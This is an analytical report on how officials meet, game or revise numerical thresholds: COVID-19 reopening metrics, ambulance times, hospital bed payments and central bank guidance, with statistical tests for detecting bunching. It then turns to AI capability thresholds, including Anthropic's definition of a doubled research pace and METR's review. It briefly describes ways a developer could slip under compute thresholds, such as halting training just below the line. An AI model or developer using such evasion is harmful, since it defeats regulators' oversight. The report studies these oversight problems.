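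The city had first redefined the criterion to require a 14-day decline in "community spread", which excluded infections in jails, shelters and nursing homes and dated each case by the start of symptoms. The health department said this was more accurate because it charted how many infectious people were out in public on a given day. But the department learned when symptoms began from interviews held days or weeks after the positive test. On July 14 the city's chart showed 24 infectious people for the latest days, and by July 20 the figure for the same days had risen to 62. Hrabar found that the most recent seven to nine days always showed a decline. If so, a 14-day decline needed only five to seven days of real improvement.

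On June 19 Bowser announced that the city had met the goal. The next day the public dashboard showed a new spike, which by Hrabar's reading should have set the count back three days. The spike then disappeared, but Hrabar had posted a screenshot, and a reporter at the local news site DCist noticed the difference.

At a press conference on June 22, Mayor Bowser confirmed a spike but said that reopening didn't need to wait, because the city had already met the metric. Hrabar requested the city's internal messages under the freedom of information law. By her account, they showed that the mayor's communications staff had told the technology office to delete and conceal the data. When reporters asked about the messages, Bowser replied, "that's not news". Six days after Hrabar passed the messages on, the city retired the metric, and its health director, LaQuandra Nesbitt, said the public had misunderstood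 it.

Hrabar wrote as the accuser, but a screenshot supports her central claim, and the mayor did not deny the deletion. The city replied that once a criterion has been met, later data cannot undo it. A rule could say that, but Washington's apparently didn't say either way. The reply also doesn't explain why anyone needed to remove the spike. Hrabar adds that cases doubled three weeks after the reopening, but this is weak evidence against the decision because cases were rising in much of the country that summer.

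According to a chart on the new dashboard, the city had tried to reach more than 97 percent of infected people's close contacts within two days. The city later disclosed, in a document several clicks away, that the figure included calls made at any time.

### Comparing reported deaths with all deaths

Most false reports can't be proved with a wiretap or screenshot, so an outsider needs a second count that the suspected reporter doesn't control. For deaths, the civil registry usually provides one. An official can leave COVID-19 off a report, but the registry still records the death because families need a death certificate to bury someone or settle an estate.

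Excess mortality is the number of deaths from all causes minus the number expected based on earlier years. Suppose a region normally has 1,000 deaths a week and now has 1,300, of which it attributes 120 to COVID-19. The excess is 300, which leaves 180 deaths unexplained. Ariel Karlinsky and Dmitry Kobak made this comparison for about a hundred countries in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). Many countries had reported their COVID-19 deaths accurately, but others, including Russia, Nicaragua and Uzbekistan, had reported far too few. In Tajikistan, excess deaths were about a hundred times the reported COVID-19 deaths. WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths.

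A gap between reported COVID-19 deaths and excess deaths doesn't prove that anyone lied. Some people die of COVID-19 without being tested, and some die because they stayed away from a crowded hospital. Lockdowns also prevent some deaths, such as those from influenza, which makes the excess understate deaths from COVID-19. A hundredfold gap is very hard to explain by poor testing alone, but a twofold or threefold gap might involve no false reporting.

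The method is also slow and coarse. Deaths come weeks after infections, and registries need more weeks to complete their figures, so the results come long after a government has lifted its measures. A weekly total of 1,000 varies by about 30 in either direction by chance, which is enough to hide 20 missing deaths. The method also would not have detected the change Razza allegedly asked for, because spreading deaths over a few days leaves the monthly total the same.

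Spreading cases across days can also make the daily figures too smooth. If a region averages 100 independent cases a day, chance makes the daily count vary by about 10. The probability that it stays between 97 and 103 every day for two weeks is less than one in 70 million. Real infections come in clusters and laboratories slow down at weekends, so honest counts should vary even more. Kobak's *Underdispersion* (2022) found suspiciously little variation in the national figures of several countries, including Russia. A laboratory that can process exactly 100 positive samples a day would also produce a flat line, so smooth figures are grounds for investigation but don't prove false reporting.

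### Testing for a pile-up at the threshold

Bunching is an excess of reported values just on the favorable side of a threshold. If restrictions end at 50 cases per 100,000 and officials shade their figures to get there, there should be more reports of 48 and 49 than expected, and fewer of 51 and 52. A single reading can't show bunching, even one that looks suspicious, such as Ohio's final 49.5.

The economist Justin McCrary published the standard test in 2008. An analyst first sorts the readings into narrow bins, making sure that no bin straddles the threshold. The analyst then fits a line to the heights of the bins on each side separately, giving the nearest bins the most weight, and extends both lines to the threshold. Honest readings should give about the same height from either side. The test statistic is the difference between the logarithms of the two heights,

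θ = ln *f*₊ − ln *f*₋,

where *f*₊ is the density of readings just above the threshold and *f*₋ the density just below it. Its standard error is approximately

√( (24/5) × (1/*f*₊ + 1/*f*₋) / (*nh*) ),

where *n* is the number of readings and *h* is how far the analyst looks on each side.

For example, a test might use 2,000 weekly readings from many counties and compare those within five points of the threshold on either side. Suppose 2 percent of the readings fall within each point just above the threshold and 3 percent within each point just below it, so the favorable side has 50 percent more. Then θ is −0.41, about twice its standard error of 0.20 in size, which is just enough to be statistically significant. With 200 readings, the same pile-up would be indistinguishable from chance. Detecting a pile-up of only 10 percent would take more than 30,000 readings.

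The test assumes that honest values would be spread smoothly across the threshold. Round numbers break this assumption, and so does any other rule that uses the same threshold. The test also treats the readings as independent, although a county's rate today is nearly the same as its rate yesterday, and an analyst who ignores this will find too many jumps. Finally, it assumes that everyone who manipulates the figures pushes them in the same direction. If some counties want to be just under 50 and others, perhaps to keep emergency funds, want to be just over it, their effects can cancel out.

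The test would miss much gaming. If every county cuts testing by a fifth, all the rates fall together and no jump appears at 50. If an official changes a figure from 80 to 30, the false figure is too far from the threshold to add to a jump there. A jump can also occur without gaming, because people sometimes work harder when they are close to a target.

### Ambulances and the eighth minute

The best-known example of bunching comes from English ambulance services. The government wanted them to respond within eight minutes to 75 percent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. The number of responses should decline gradually with each later minute, but Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) describes how the number reported by some services jumped just before eight minutes and fell sharply just after. The health service's inspectors found that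 about a third of the services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

A crew can drive faster, but it can hardly arrange to arrive at seven minutes and fifty seconds repeatedly, so real effort is unlikely to explain such a sharp drop.

The pile-up also gives a rough idea of how much the corrections mattered. Suppose a service reports 750 of 1,000 calls within eight minutes, with 90 calls in the eighth minute and only 25 in the ninth. If a smooth curve would put about 60 calls in the eighth minute and 55 in the ninth, staff moved about 30 calls, and the true figure is about 72 percent instead of 75, which narrowly misses the target.

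Services can also improve their figures without producing a pile-up of response times just under the target. They did not all start the clock at the same moment, and starting it later shortens every recorded time by the same amount. They also chose which calls to class as life-threatening, and the share ranged from under 10 percent of emergency calls to over 50 percent. A service can meet the target by leaving difficult calls out of this category.

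Bevan and Richard Hamblin compared the four countries of the United Kingdom in *Hitting and Missing Targets by Ambulance Services* (2009). All four had used the eight-minute target, but only England included it in public star ratings that shamed failing services. England met the target, and the other three missed it by large margins. Changing recorded times by a few seconds is unlikely to close a gap that large, so some of the English improvement was probably real, though public pressure seems to have produced altered records as well as faster ambulances.

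### German hospitals and the 25 percent line

From November 18, 2020, German hospitals had a motive and an opportunity to misreport. The government paid them between €360 and €760 a day for each bed left unfilled compared with 2019, but only in counties where weekly incidence was at least 70 per 100,000 and fewer than 25 percent of intensive-care beds were free. Hospitals reported their own intensive-care beds every day. They lost money if they sent no report, but nobody audited the reports for accuracy. A bed counted as free only if it was immediately available with its equipment and staff, which outsiders could hardly check.

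Hospitals could qualify for payments by leaving just a few beds out of their reports. The average county has 65 intensive-care beds. If 47 are occupied, 28 percent are free. If the county's hospitals report three fewer beds, the share falls to 24 percent and all of them qualify. A hospital with 100 more empty beds than in 2019 would then receive €36,000 to €76,000 a day. The scheme paid out about €7 billion, and Germany's Federal Audit Office was among those who suspected that hospitals were understating their capacity.

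Reif and Schubert (2023), in *Hospital Capacity Reporting in Germany During COVID-19*, looked for signs of this in 394 of Germany's 401 counties over 152 days, or 59,888 county-days. They first plotted the share of free beds on days when incidence was at least 70. The readings piled up at exactly 25 percent and 50 percent, as one would expect when many hospitals have 8 or 12 beds. They did not pile up just below 25 percent, where the money was. (Exactly 25 percent did not qualify.)

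In their main analysis, they compared each county, over the ten days before and after its incidence reached 70, when a low share of free beds became valuable, with counties that had not reached that level. The total number of beds is more informative than the free share, because more infections fill beds and lower the free share without any cheating, but don't reduce the total unless nurses fall ill too. The estimated change in the total stayed close to zero for six days, then turned slightly negative with a very wide margin of error.

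The share of free beds fell by about three percentage points on the fifth day, a statistically significant drop. But standard methods of this kind can mislead when counties cross the threshold at different times and some later drop back below it. Using an estimator designed for that problem, Reif and Schubert found effects near zero for both outcomes and only a hint of a downward trend. Even the first result fits an ordinary surge of patients better than false reporting, because the total number of beds had not clearly changed.

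They also looked for gaming in the counties where it should have been easiest: those where a single hospital had all the intensive-care beds and didn't need to coordinate with others, the 36 where every hospital was private, and the 77 that were within three beds of qualifying. None of these groups showed a significant drop in reported beds. Neither did the second or third wave when analyzed separately, which is evidence against the idea that hospitals learned to cheat over time.

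Reif and Schubert found no clear evidence of misreporting, so they tested whether their method could have detected it. They created artificial data in which a quarter, half or three quarters of the counties understated their beds whenever a cut of up to 30 percent would bring in the money. In these simulations a jump appeared below 25 percent, and the estimates clearly showed the missing beds when many counties cheated. Reif and Schubert concluded that real hospitals had not misreported on an economically meaningful scale, and that their method would have detected even moderate misreporting.

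A small amount of cheating could still have gone undetected. If 20 counties had each hidden three beds, the average across all 394 would have fallen by 0.15 of a bed, far too little to notice. But if each of those counties had 200 unfilled beds at €500 a day, together they would have collected €2 million a day. The data were also county totals, so ordinary changes at neighboring hospitals could hide one hospital's false report, and the main analysis ends on April 8, 2021, about two months before the scheme ended. Hospitals that had lowered their figures before incidence reached 70 would have been harder to catch, because the method tests for a change at that point. However, the government announced the bed condition only two days before it took effect, and reported capacity didn't become noticeably more or less variable around that time.

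### Why the hospitals apparently didn't cheat

Part of the explanation is that many hospitals had no need to report falsely. On the day before the scheme began, 49 percent of counties already had less than 25 percent of their beds free, and the average over the whole period was 21 percent. The government also waived the bed condition from December 17 in counties where incidence was at least 200, and from January 15 where it was at least 150, so hospitals in the worst-hit counties would then have earned nothing from a false report.

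Coordination was a further obstacle, because the average county had almost three hospitals with intensive care and each could hope that another would take the risk of understating its beds. This can't be the whole explanation, since hospitals that were alone in their county apparently didn't cheat either. Managers told Reif and Schubert that they were too busy with patients and new paperwork to plan false reports. That is plausible for the winter of 2020, but managers who had cheated would be unlikely to admit it.

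The comparison with ambulances suggests another reason. An ambulance clerk who altered a time already knew that the call had taken eight minutes and twenty seconds, and needed to change only one entry. A German hospital had to report its beds without knowing what its neighbors would report that day. Colleagues also used the register to decide where to send critically ill patients, so hiding a bed could mean turning away someone who needed it. Reif and Schubert recommend that hospital computer systems report capacity automatically, mainly because accurate figures help place patients.

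The German threshold released money and did not end restrictions, so the result applies only partly to end conditions. It does show that hospitals under strain may report honestly even when nobody audits them and they could gain money by lying. But to help its region reopen, a hospital would have to overstate its free beds, which would bring it no payment and might bring it more patients than it could treat. Politicians who want to announce the reopening have a stronger motive to falsify the figures. In Sicily, the alleged changes took place in a regional department that answered to those politicians and handled the figures after the laboratories had sent them in.

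## Moving or dropping the threshold

Officials who can change the rule do not need to falsify the figures. They can raise or lower the threshold, choose another indicator, replace the number with a date, or keep the measure in force after the indicator has met the condition. They usually do this in public, so people mostly dispute whether the old number had become wrong or merely inconvenient.

### Osaka's warning lights

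On May 5, 2020, just after Japan extended its state of emergency, the governor of Osaka, Hirofumi Yoshimura, proposed numerical conditions for ending the prefecture's closures. He wanted residents and businesses, after a month of restrictions, to know what those conditions were, according to Osaka Prefecture's minutes, *第15回大阪府新型コロナウイルス対策本部会議 議事概要* (2020). The prefecture would show the state of the epidemic with green, yellow and red lights. Two of its indicators counted untraced cases, meaning patients whose source of infection officials could not find.

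One of these caused trouble within three weeks. It divided the past week's untraced cases by those of the week before, and a ratio of 1 or more was enough to turn the light yellow. The ratio rose from 0.91 on May 23 to 1.43 on May 24, although officials found no untraced cases on either day. The latest week's total was 10 both times, but the earlier week's had fallen from 11 to 7. Osaka Prefecture's daily table shows a green light throughout. On May 28 the prefecture added a rule that this ratio alone could not turn the light yellow.

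The arithmetic supports this change, although changing a rule after a figure has crossed the threshold is usually a bad sign. When cases are level, chance alone makes one week's count at least as high as the last slightly more than half the time, so a limit of 1 was bound to give false alarms. Only 0.3 percent of tests were positive that day. The prefecture could have found the flaw in the limit on May 5.

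The larger revision came on July 3, in Osaka Prefecture's *"Osaka Model" Revised Version* (2020).

| Condition for yellow | From May 2020 | From July 3, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Untraced cases compared with the week before | Ratio of 1 or more | Ratio of 2 or more |
| Untraced cases per day, 7-day average | 5 to 10 or more | 10 or more |
| Third condition | 7% or more of tests positive | 120 or more cases in a week, at least half of them in the last three days |
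| How many conditions must hold | Any one (from May 28, not the ratio alone) | All |

Ten untraced cases a day had been enough under the old rule, so any outbreak that met the new rule also met the old one. The revision could therefore only delay the automatic warning. The prefecture's Japanese text acknowledged that the higher level would miss slow rises. To make up for this, if weekly cases reached 2.5 per 100,000 people, officials would decide whether to turn on the yellow light. The chair of the expert panel had proposed adding a lower warning level, and the prefecture replied that it would alert residents when necessary even without a yellow light.

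The prefecture said it revised the threshold because it had become better at containing clusters and finding hospital beds, and because residents had adopted safer habits. Yoshimura also had economic reasons. According to Osaka Prefecture's minutes, he told the experts on June 22 that applications for public assistance in Osaka City had reportedly risen by about 40 percent, and that the final decision belonged to politicians. But if he wanted to avoid a warning, the new threshold did not prevent one. *Osaka towers lit up in yellow as coronavirus infections climb* (2020) reported that the yellow light came on when the prefecture announced 32 new cases on July 12, nine days after the revision.

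As written, the rule for the red light required 70 percent of the beds for severe cases to fill within 25 days of the yellow light. That window closed in early August, but the prefecture turned on the red light on December 3 anyway. It then required occupancy to stay below 60 percent for seven days in a row before the light could go off. In July 2021, after the Alpha variant had filled hospitals unusually fast, the prefecture lowered the threshold for red.

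The threshold for ending the warning rose steeply. Under Osaka Prefecture's 2020 rule, weekly cases had to fall below 0.5 per 100,000, or about 6 a day in a population of 8.8 million. When the prefecture returned to green in October 2021, it had 73 cases a day. There was a good argument for raising the limit, because a warning that is always on gives people no information. In a survey the prefecture cited in March 2021, the share of residents who considered the warning lights important fell from 39.9 percent in the second wave to 33.9 percent in the third.

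### The CDC's new indicators

On February 25, 2022, the CDC changed the indicators behind its mask advice. Its *Guidance for Implementing COVID-19 Prevention Strategies* of July 2021 had graded counties by weekly cases and by test positivity, using the worse of the two grades. It advised everyone to wear masks indoors where transmission was "substantial" or "high". Substantial transmission began at 50 weekly cases per 100,000 people or 8 percent positivity, according to Science News' *How to interpret the CDC's new mask guidelines*.

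The new Community Levels depended mainly on hospital admissions and the share of beds occupied by COVID-19 patients. The CDC used cases only to choose between two hospital scales, with the cutoff at 200 cases per 100,000 people. It recommended masks for everyone only at the high level.

| | Old transmission levels | New Community Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Counties where the CDC advised masks for everyone | 91% or 95% (substantial or high) | 37% (high) |
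| Other counties | 9% or 5% | Just under 40% medium, 23% low |

Science News gave the 91 percent figure for the week of February 20 to 26, while The Washington Times (2022) gave 95 percent. Campbell County, Wyoming, went straight from high transmission to a low Community Level only because the method changed.

Infections were also falling quickly. Under the new system, about a third of counties would have been rated low or medium a week earlier, and more than half were by February 25, Greta Massetti of the agency's COVID-19 team said at a briefing (CDC, 2022). By March 10, more than 98 percent of Americans lived in counties rated low or medium (CDC, 2022). Some of the relief would therefore have come under the old rule, but later.

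The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, argued that vaccination and earlier infections had made severe disease less likely, so the agency should concentrate on protecting hospitals and people at high risk. The hospital data were also better than the case counts, many of which left out home tests. About 6,000 hospitals had to report every weekday, and coverage was usually above 95 percent. The agency counted every patient who had COVID-19, including those admitted for something else. An agency that only wanted lower levels would have avoided this, because it raised the hospital figures.

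People fall ill a week or more before they go to the hospital, and Alyssa Bilinski, who models infectious diseases, told Science News that communities using the new indicators might respond too late to a surge. At the briefing, a reporter from San Jose objected that readers wanted to know how to avoid catching the virus, and hospital strain is a poor guide to that. Another reporter noted that Los Angeles County had tied its mask mandate to the CDC's old advice. When a local government adopts a federal agency's threshold, the agency can change the local end condition without a local vote.

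Walensky said the CDC had tested the new levels on the Alpha, Delta and Omicron waves and found that they could predict weeks ahead. *Generating simple classification rules to predict local surges in COVID-19 hospitalizations* later criticized the levels because the CDC had not explicitly linked them to whether local hospitals would exceed capacity. The case for using hospital data is therefore stronger than the case for these cut-offs.

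### A date or a judgement instead of a number

In May 2021, Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, replaced his threshold with a date. The order of events on the day he announced this suggests he was responding to the legislature. According to the law firm Bricker Graydon's *Ohio's COVID-19 health order to be removed June 2* (2021), DeWine's office scheduled his address after Representative Scott Wiggam said he and others would introduce a resolution to repeal every COVID-19 health order. Lawmakers could not vote on the resolution until June 23.

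DeWine kept some control over how the orders ended by acting three weeks earlier. Yellow Springs News (2021) reported that he left the orders for nursing homes and assisted living facilities in place, which the resolution would also have cancelled. He also gave a health reason, that everyone aged 12 or older could now get a vaccine. The youngest of them were newly eligible, but Ohio had been vaccinating people for months when he set the goal in March. He could have allowed for vaccination in the original number, or explained in May why it now justified a higher one.

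Tokyo dropped its numerical threshold without setting a date in its place. On July 1, 2020, it replaced its alert system with a list of indicators, including positive tests and patients in critical condition, but specified no number of new cases that would bring restrictions back, according to Steen (2020), in *Governor Koike reveals the new way Tokyo will monitor coronavirus*. Officials would use their own judgement instead. That summer, by contrast, the chair of Osaka's expert panel considered clear numbers essential if residents were to act on them, though he granted that a trend is hard to express as a number.

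### Keeping the measure after meeting the condition

Unlike El Salvador, Osaka had a numerical end condition in 2022, which required that fewer than 50 percent of all COVID-19 beds and fewer than 40 percent of beds for severe cases be occupied for seven days in a row. Osaka met the condition on March 29 but kept its red light on until April 25. By April 20, occupancy was down to 25.8 percent overall and 6.0 percent for severe cases, according to Osaka Prefecture.

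The prefecture had declared a period of special vigilance until April 24 because people mix more around the start of Japan's fiscal year, so residents at least knew when the April delay would end. In May it also delayed the change from yellow to green. It met the condition for green on May 9 but waited until May 23, explaining that it wanted to see how the spring holidays affected infections. Its rules allowed both delays because they told officials to consider expert advice and the wider situation before changing the light. Under such rules, officials may end an emergency once the threshold is met, but they don't have to.

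The Bank of England set a threshold of this kind on August 7, 2013, when it announced that it did not intend to raise its main interest rate from 0.5 percent, a record low, "at least until" unemployment fell to 7 percent (Bank of England, 2013). It also set three "knockout" conditions that would end the commitment early, two on inflation and one on financial stability (Office for Budget Responsibility [OBR], 2013).

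The Bank of England did not expect unemployment to fall to 7 percent until 2016. But it had already fallen to 7.1 percent in the three months to November 2013, according to Central Banking's *Vaguer guidance in vogue as unemployment continues to confound*. The rate-setting committee said it saw no immediate need to raise interest rates even at 7 percent. In February 2014 the Bank forecast that unemployment would pass the 7 percent threshold that quarter, and its governor, Mark Carney, announced a "new phase" of guidance based on spare capacity in the economy, The Independent reported. The Bank did not raise rates until November 2017.

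This did not break the promise, because the Bank had insisted that 7 percent was a threshold and not a trigger, according to Economics Online's *Forward guidance*, and its stated aim from the start was to reduce economic slack. Unemployment was a stand-in for slack, and it had fallen faster than the Bank thought slack had. The new guidance may have been closer to the Bank's aim, but outsiders found it harder to check. Anyone can look up the unemployment rate, whereas slack has to be estimated, and the guidance depended on the Bank's own estimate.

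### When an old number becomes wrong

A case threshold usually stands for some amount of serious illness. If a share *h* of cases leads to a hospital admission, a threshold of *T* cases allows *hT* admissions. To allow the same number after *h* changes, officials should set

*T*(new) = *T*(old) × *h*(old) / *h*(new).

If 4 percent of cases lead to hospital admission, a threshold of 50 cases corresponds to 2 admissions. If vaccines or a milder variant cut that share to 1 percent, it takes 200 cases to produce 2 admissions, and officials who keep the threshold at 50 are imposing restrictions at a quarter of the harm they originally accepted.

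In Osaka Prefecture's collection of expert opinions from May 2022, the panel's chair wrote that new cases among people aged 60 or older peaked at 12 times the previous wave's level when Omicron arrived, but peak use of beds for severe cases was about the same. Judged by severe beds alone, the old case threshold was about 12 times too strict, and he supported dropping it. However, severe beds are an incomplete measure because Omicron also filled ordinary beds.

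The formula can also justify a lower threshold. Jay Varma, an epidemiologist who thought the CDC had chosen the best options available, told Science News that the 200-case threshold might have to be lowered if a variant as contagious as Omicron but more dangerous appeared.

Lifting Ohio's orders at 123 cases instead of 50 would have kept illness within the level DeWine accepted in March only if the average case had become about 59 percent less dangerous. That is conceivable because the state vaccinated older people first, but the claim needed evidence.

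### Telling revision from evasion

An official who keeps the threshold only when it produces the decision they want, and changes it otherwise, can decide as freely as if there were no threshold. They can still point to a number when it suits them. Residents who expect the threshold to move also have less reason to make sacrifices to reach it.

Three questions help separate gaming from honest revision. Did officials state their reason before the indicator neared the threshold? Could the same reasoning have led to a stricter rule? Who approved the change?

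| | Osaka, July 2020 | CDC, February 2022 | Ohio, May 2021 | Bank of England, February 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason stated in advance | In a draft 13 days before the yellow light | No, most counties were already over the old line | No | Partly, since the Bank had said 7% was not a trigger |
| Could have become stricter | Yes, and the threshold for red later did | In principle, if a worse variant appeared | No, the change only ended the orders | Yes, if the Bank judged that little slack remained |
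| Who approved it | The prefecture, after consulting experts | The CDC | The governor, under pressure from lawmakers | The Bank |

Timing is the easiest sign of gaming to check, but it can mislead. In an epidemic, a new variant can push cases over the threshold and change what a case means in the same week, so a good reason to revise the threshold can arise just before it takes effect. A change at that point would be more suspicious if good reasons arose at random about once a year, because the chance of one arising in any particular two weeks would then be only about 4 percent.

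A record of changes in both directions is more convincing, because it shows that officials sometimes accept a rule that makes their work harder. The evidence is strongest when they tighten the rule at a time when this has immediate consequences. Osaka lowered its threshold for red between waves, when the change had little immediate effect, so its example is weaker evidence.

In each case in the table, whoever set the threshold also changed it, as AI companies do when they revise their own capability thresholds. Osaka's experts could object to a change but not veto it, and the prefecture published their opinions with its replies. An outside body is not necessarily more careful. Ohio's lawmakers, who would soon have the power to overrule the governor, wanted the orders to end regardless of the case rate.

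Officials can make a revision easier to judge by publishing the old indicator alongside the new one. Osaka kept reporting the share of positive tests after removing it from the rule. The CDC kept publishing transmission levels, so Science News could compare 91 percent under the old indicator with 37 percent under the new one within days of the change.

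## Capability thresholds for AI

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. For instance, a company might promise tighter security once a model can help a science student make a biological weapon. AI companies usually set the thresholds for their own models, run the tests and decide what the results mean.

Most of these rules specify what starts a restriction but give little detail on what ends it, partly because the measured ability hardly ever falls. A government can wait for case rates to come down in an epidemic, but a trained model keeps its abilities, and the next model usually has more. A restriction that starts at some level of ability therefore has to end for another reason, normally because somebody judges that the safeguards have become good enough. There is no agreed numerical measure of whether safeguards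 are good enough.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Laws mostly base these thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

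A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it starts. A common method multiplies the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the units of text it processes, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion units of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold and under the Californian one. An inspector can check the developer's figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran, without needing agreement on what the model can do.

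But a model's abilities are what matter, and compute is a weak guide to them because training methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the compute needed to train a given ability will fall from 10²⁶ operations today to 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and below the European threshold about five weeks later. Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, although extra compute at that stage often improves the answers. A developer could also stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Several such runs would amount to bunching, but far too few models of that size exist for the statistical test to detect it.

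The total compute used to train a model can only grow, so a model that crosses the threshold never drops back under it. Under the AI Act, a developer can still argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. In California, the threshold itself may change, because a state department must review the definition every year from 2027.

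### How Anthropic defines a doubled pace

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a numerical capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Such AI could make every other danger arrive sooner. Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires the pace to double.

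Let *v* be the pace that Anthropic observes or expects, *b* the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and *f* the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The pace has doubled if

*v* ≥ 2 × max(*b*, *f*).

The pace of progress doubles when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold scaleup in one year. Doubling the yearly scaleup to 18-fold would raise the pace to only about 1.3 times normal.

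Besides a doubled pace, the threshold requires that automated research plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

The attribution test mattered in spring 2026. Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated from Anthropic's graph that Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, scored about 8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. That gain would have taken about six months at the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, so the pace had roughly tripled. A trend line with a break at Opus 4.6 gives 67.4 points a year, more than four times the earlier pace. Both multiples are well above 2, but Anthropic concluded that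 AI had not caused the jump, according to the writer Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

Such a test is sensible, since a company that buys twice as many chips has not started a self-reinforcing process. But it leaves the result in the company's hands, because only the company holds the research records.

The baseline can move as well. If human research speeds up progress by 50% and the faster pace lasts three generations of models, that pace becomes the new *f*. The threshold then rises from two to three times the original pace. The policy's wording allows this, and it makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of AI, but it means that progress could become much faster without crossing the threshold.

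Anthropic changed the definition twice in 2026 after completely rewriting the policy in February. It described the April 2 changes as mostly clarifications, though some were substantive. With the July 8 change, it specified that a speedup from AI does not count if it only offsets a slowdown and leaves the overall pace of progress unchanged. Suppose that without AI the yearly scaleup would have slowed from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, because a ninefold increase equals two successive threefold increases, but the pace is no faster than it was in the past.

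Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without ever accelerating, whereas the threshold should capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate. The company admitted that this had been hard to turn into a workable definition. The timing was awkward because the revision made the threshold harder to meet and took effect a week before July 15, when Anthropic would next assess its models against it. The revision probably didn't affect that assessment, though, because the case it excludes requires the overall pace to be flat or slowing, and the pace was rising at the time.

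### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of July 15, including two it had not released. According to the public version, AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before. On the other route to the threshold, Anthropic's best internal model diagnosed 62.8 percent of a set of real research problems. Anthropic thought 85 percent would indicate a model that could replace its research staff.

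*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was closer to the threshold, at just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year would bring 1.97 years of baseline progress, 11 days of baseline progress short of a doubling. Washington State's practice of rounding to whole numbers would have raised this factor to 2.

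METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by July. METR also thought that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had a motive to prefer "less than two", since crossing the threshold would have called for further safeguards. But it also gave METR the figures that revealed the difference and let it publish the criticism.

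METR published a second, broader study the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR staff had spent August 12 to October 29 at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. The estimates depended heavily on what METR compared.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
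|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI scores with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models and assumptions, which matters more. The figure drops to 1.4 when all developers are included, possibly because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low on the index, making the later rise look steeper than it was. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October. AP (2026) reported the result simply as development around twice as fast as a year earlier.

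Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also explains why doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows threefold in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach a scaleup of 81. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must run at three times its old pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so raising their productivity speeds up progress less than proportionally. If labor and experimental computing matter equally, labor has to become about nine times as productive.

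Cotra's own range was four to nine times at first and perhaps ten times by now, because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. The figures are close, but staff voted with emoji on the company's messaging system, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A threshold based on researchers' own sense of their speed would have been far easier to cross.

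Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned in its draft prospectus of October 26 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner, who quotes all these documents, points out that the last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's future research.

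Anthropic may have had less reason to hide a threshold crossing from investors than from the public. A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, so it has reason to be frank about risks in a prospectus. Faster progress is also good news for someone buying shares in an AI company.

### What happens after Anthropic's threshold

The declaration didn't trigger a halt. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development, systematic checks of its models' behavior, and tougher testing of its safeguards. The company told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

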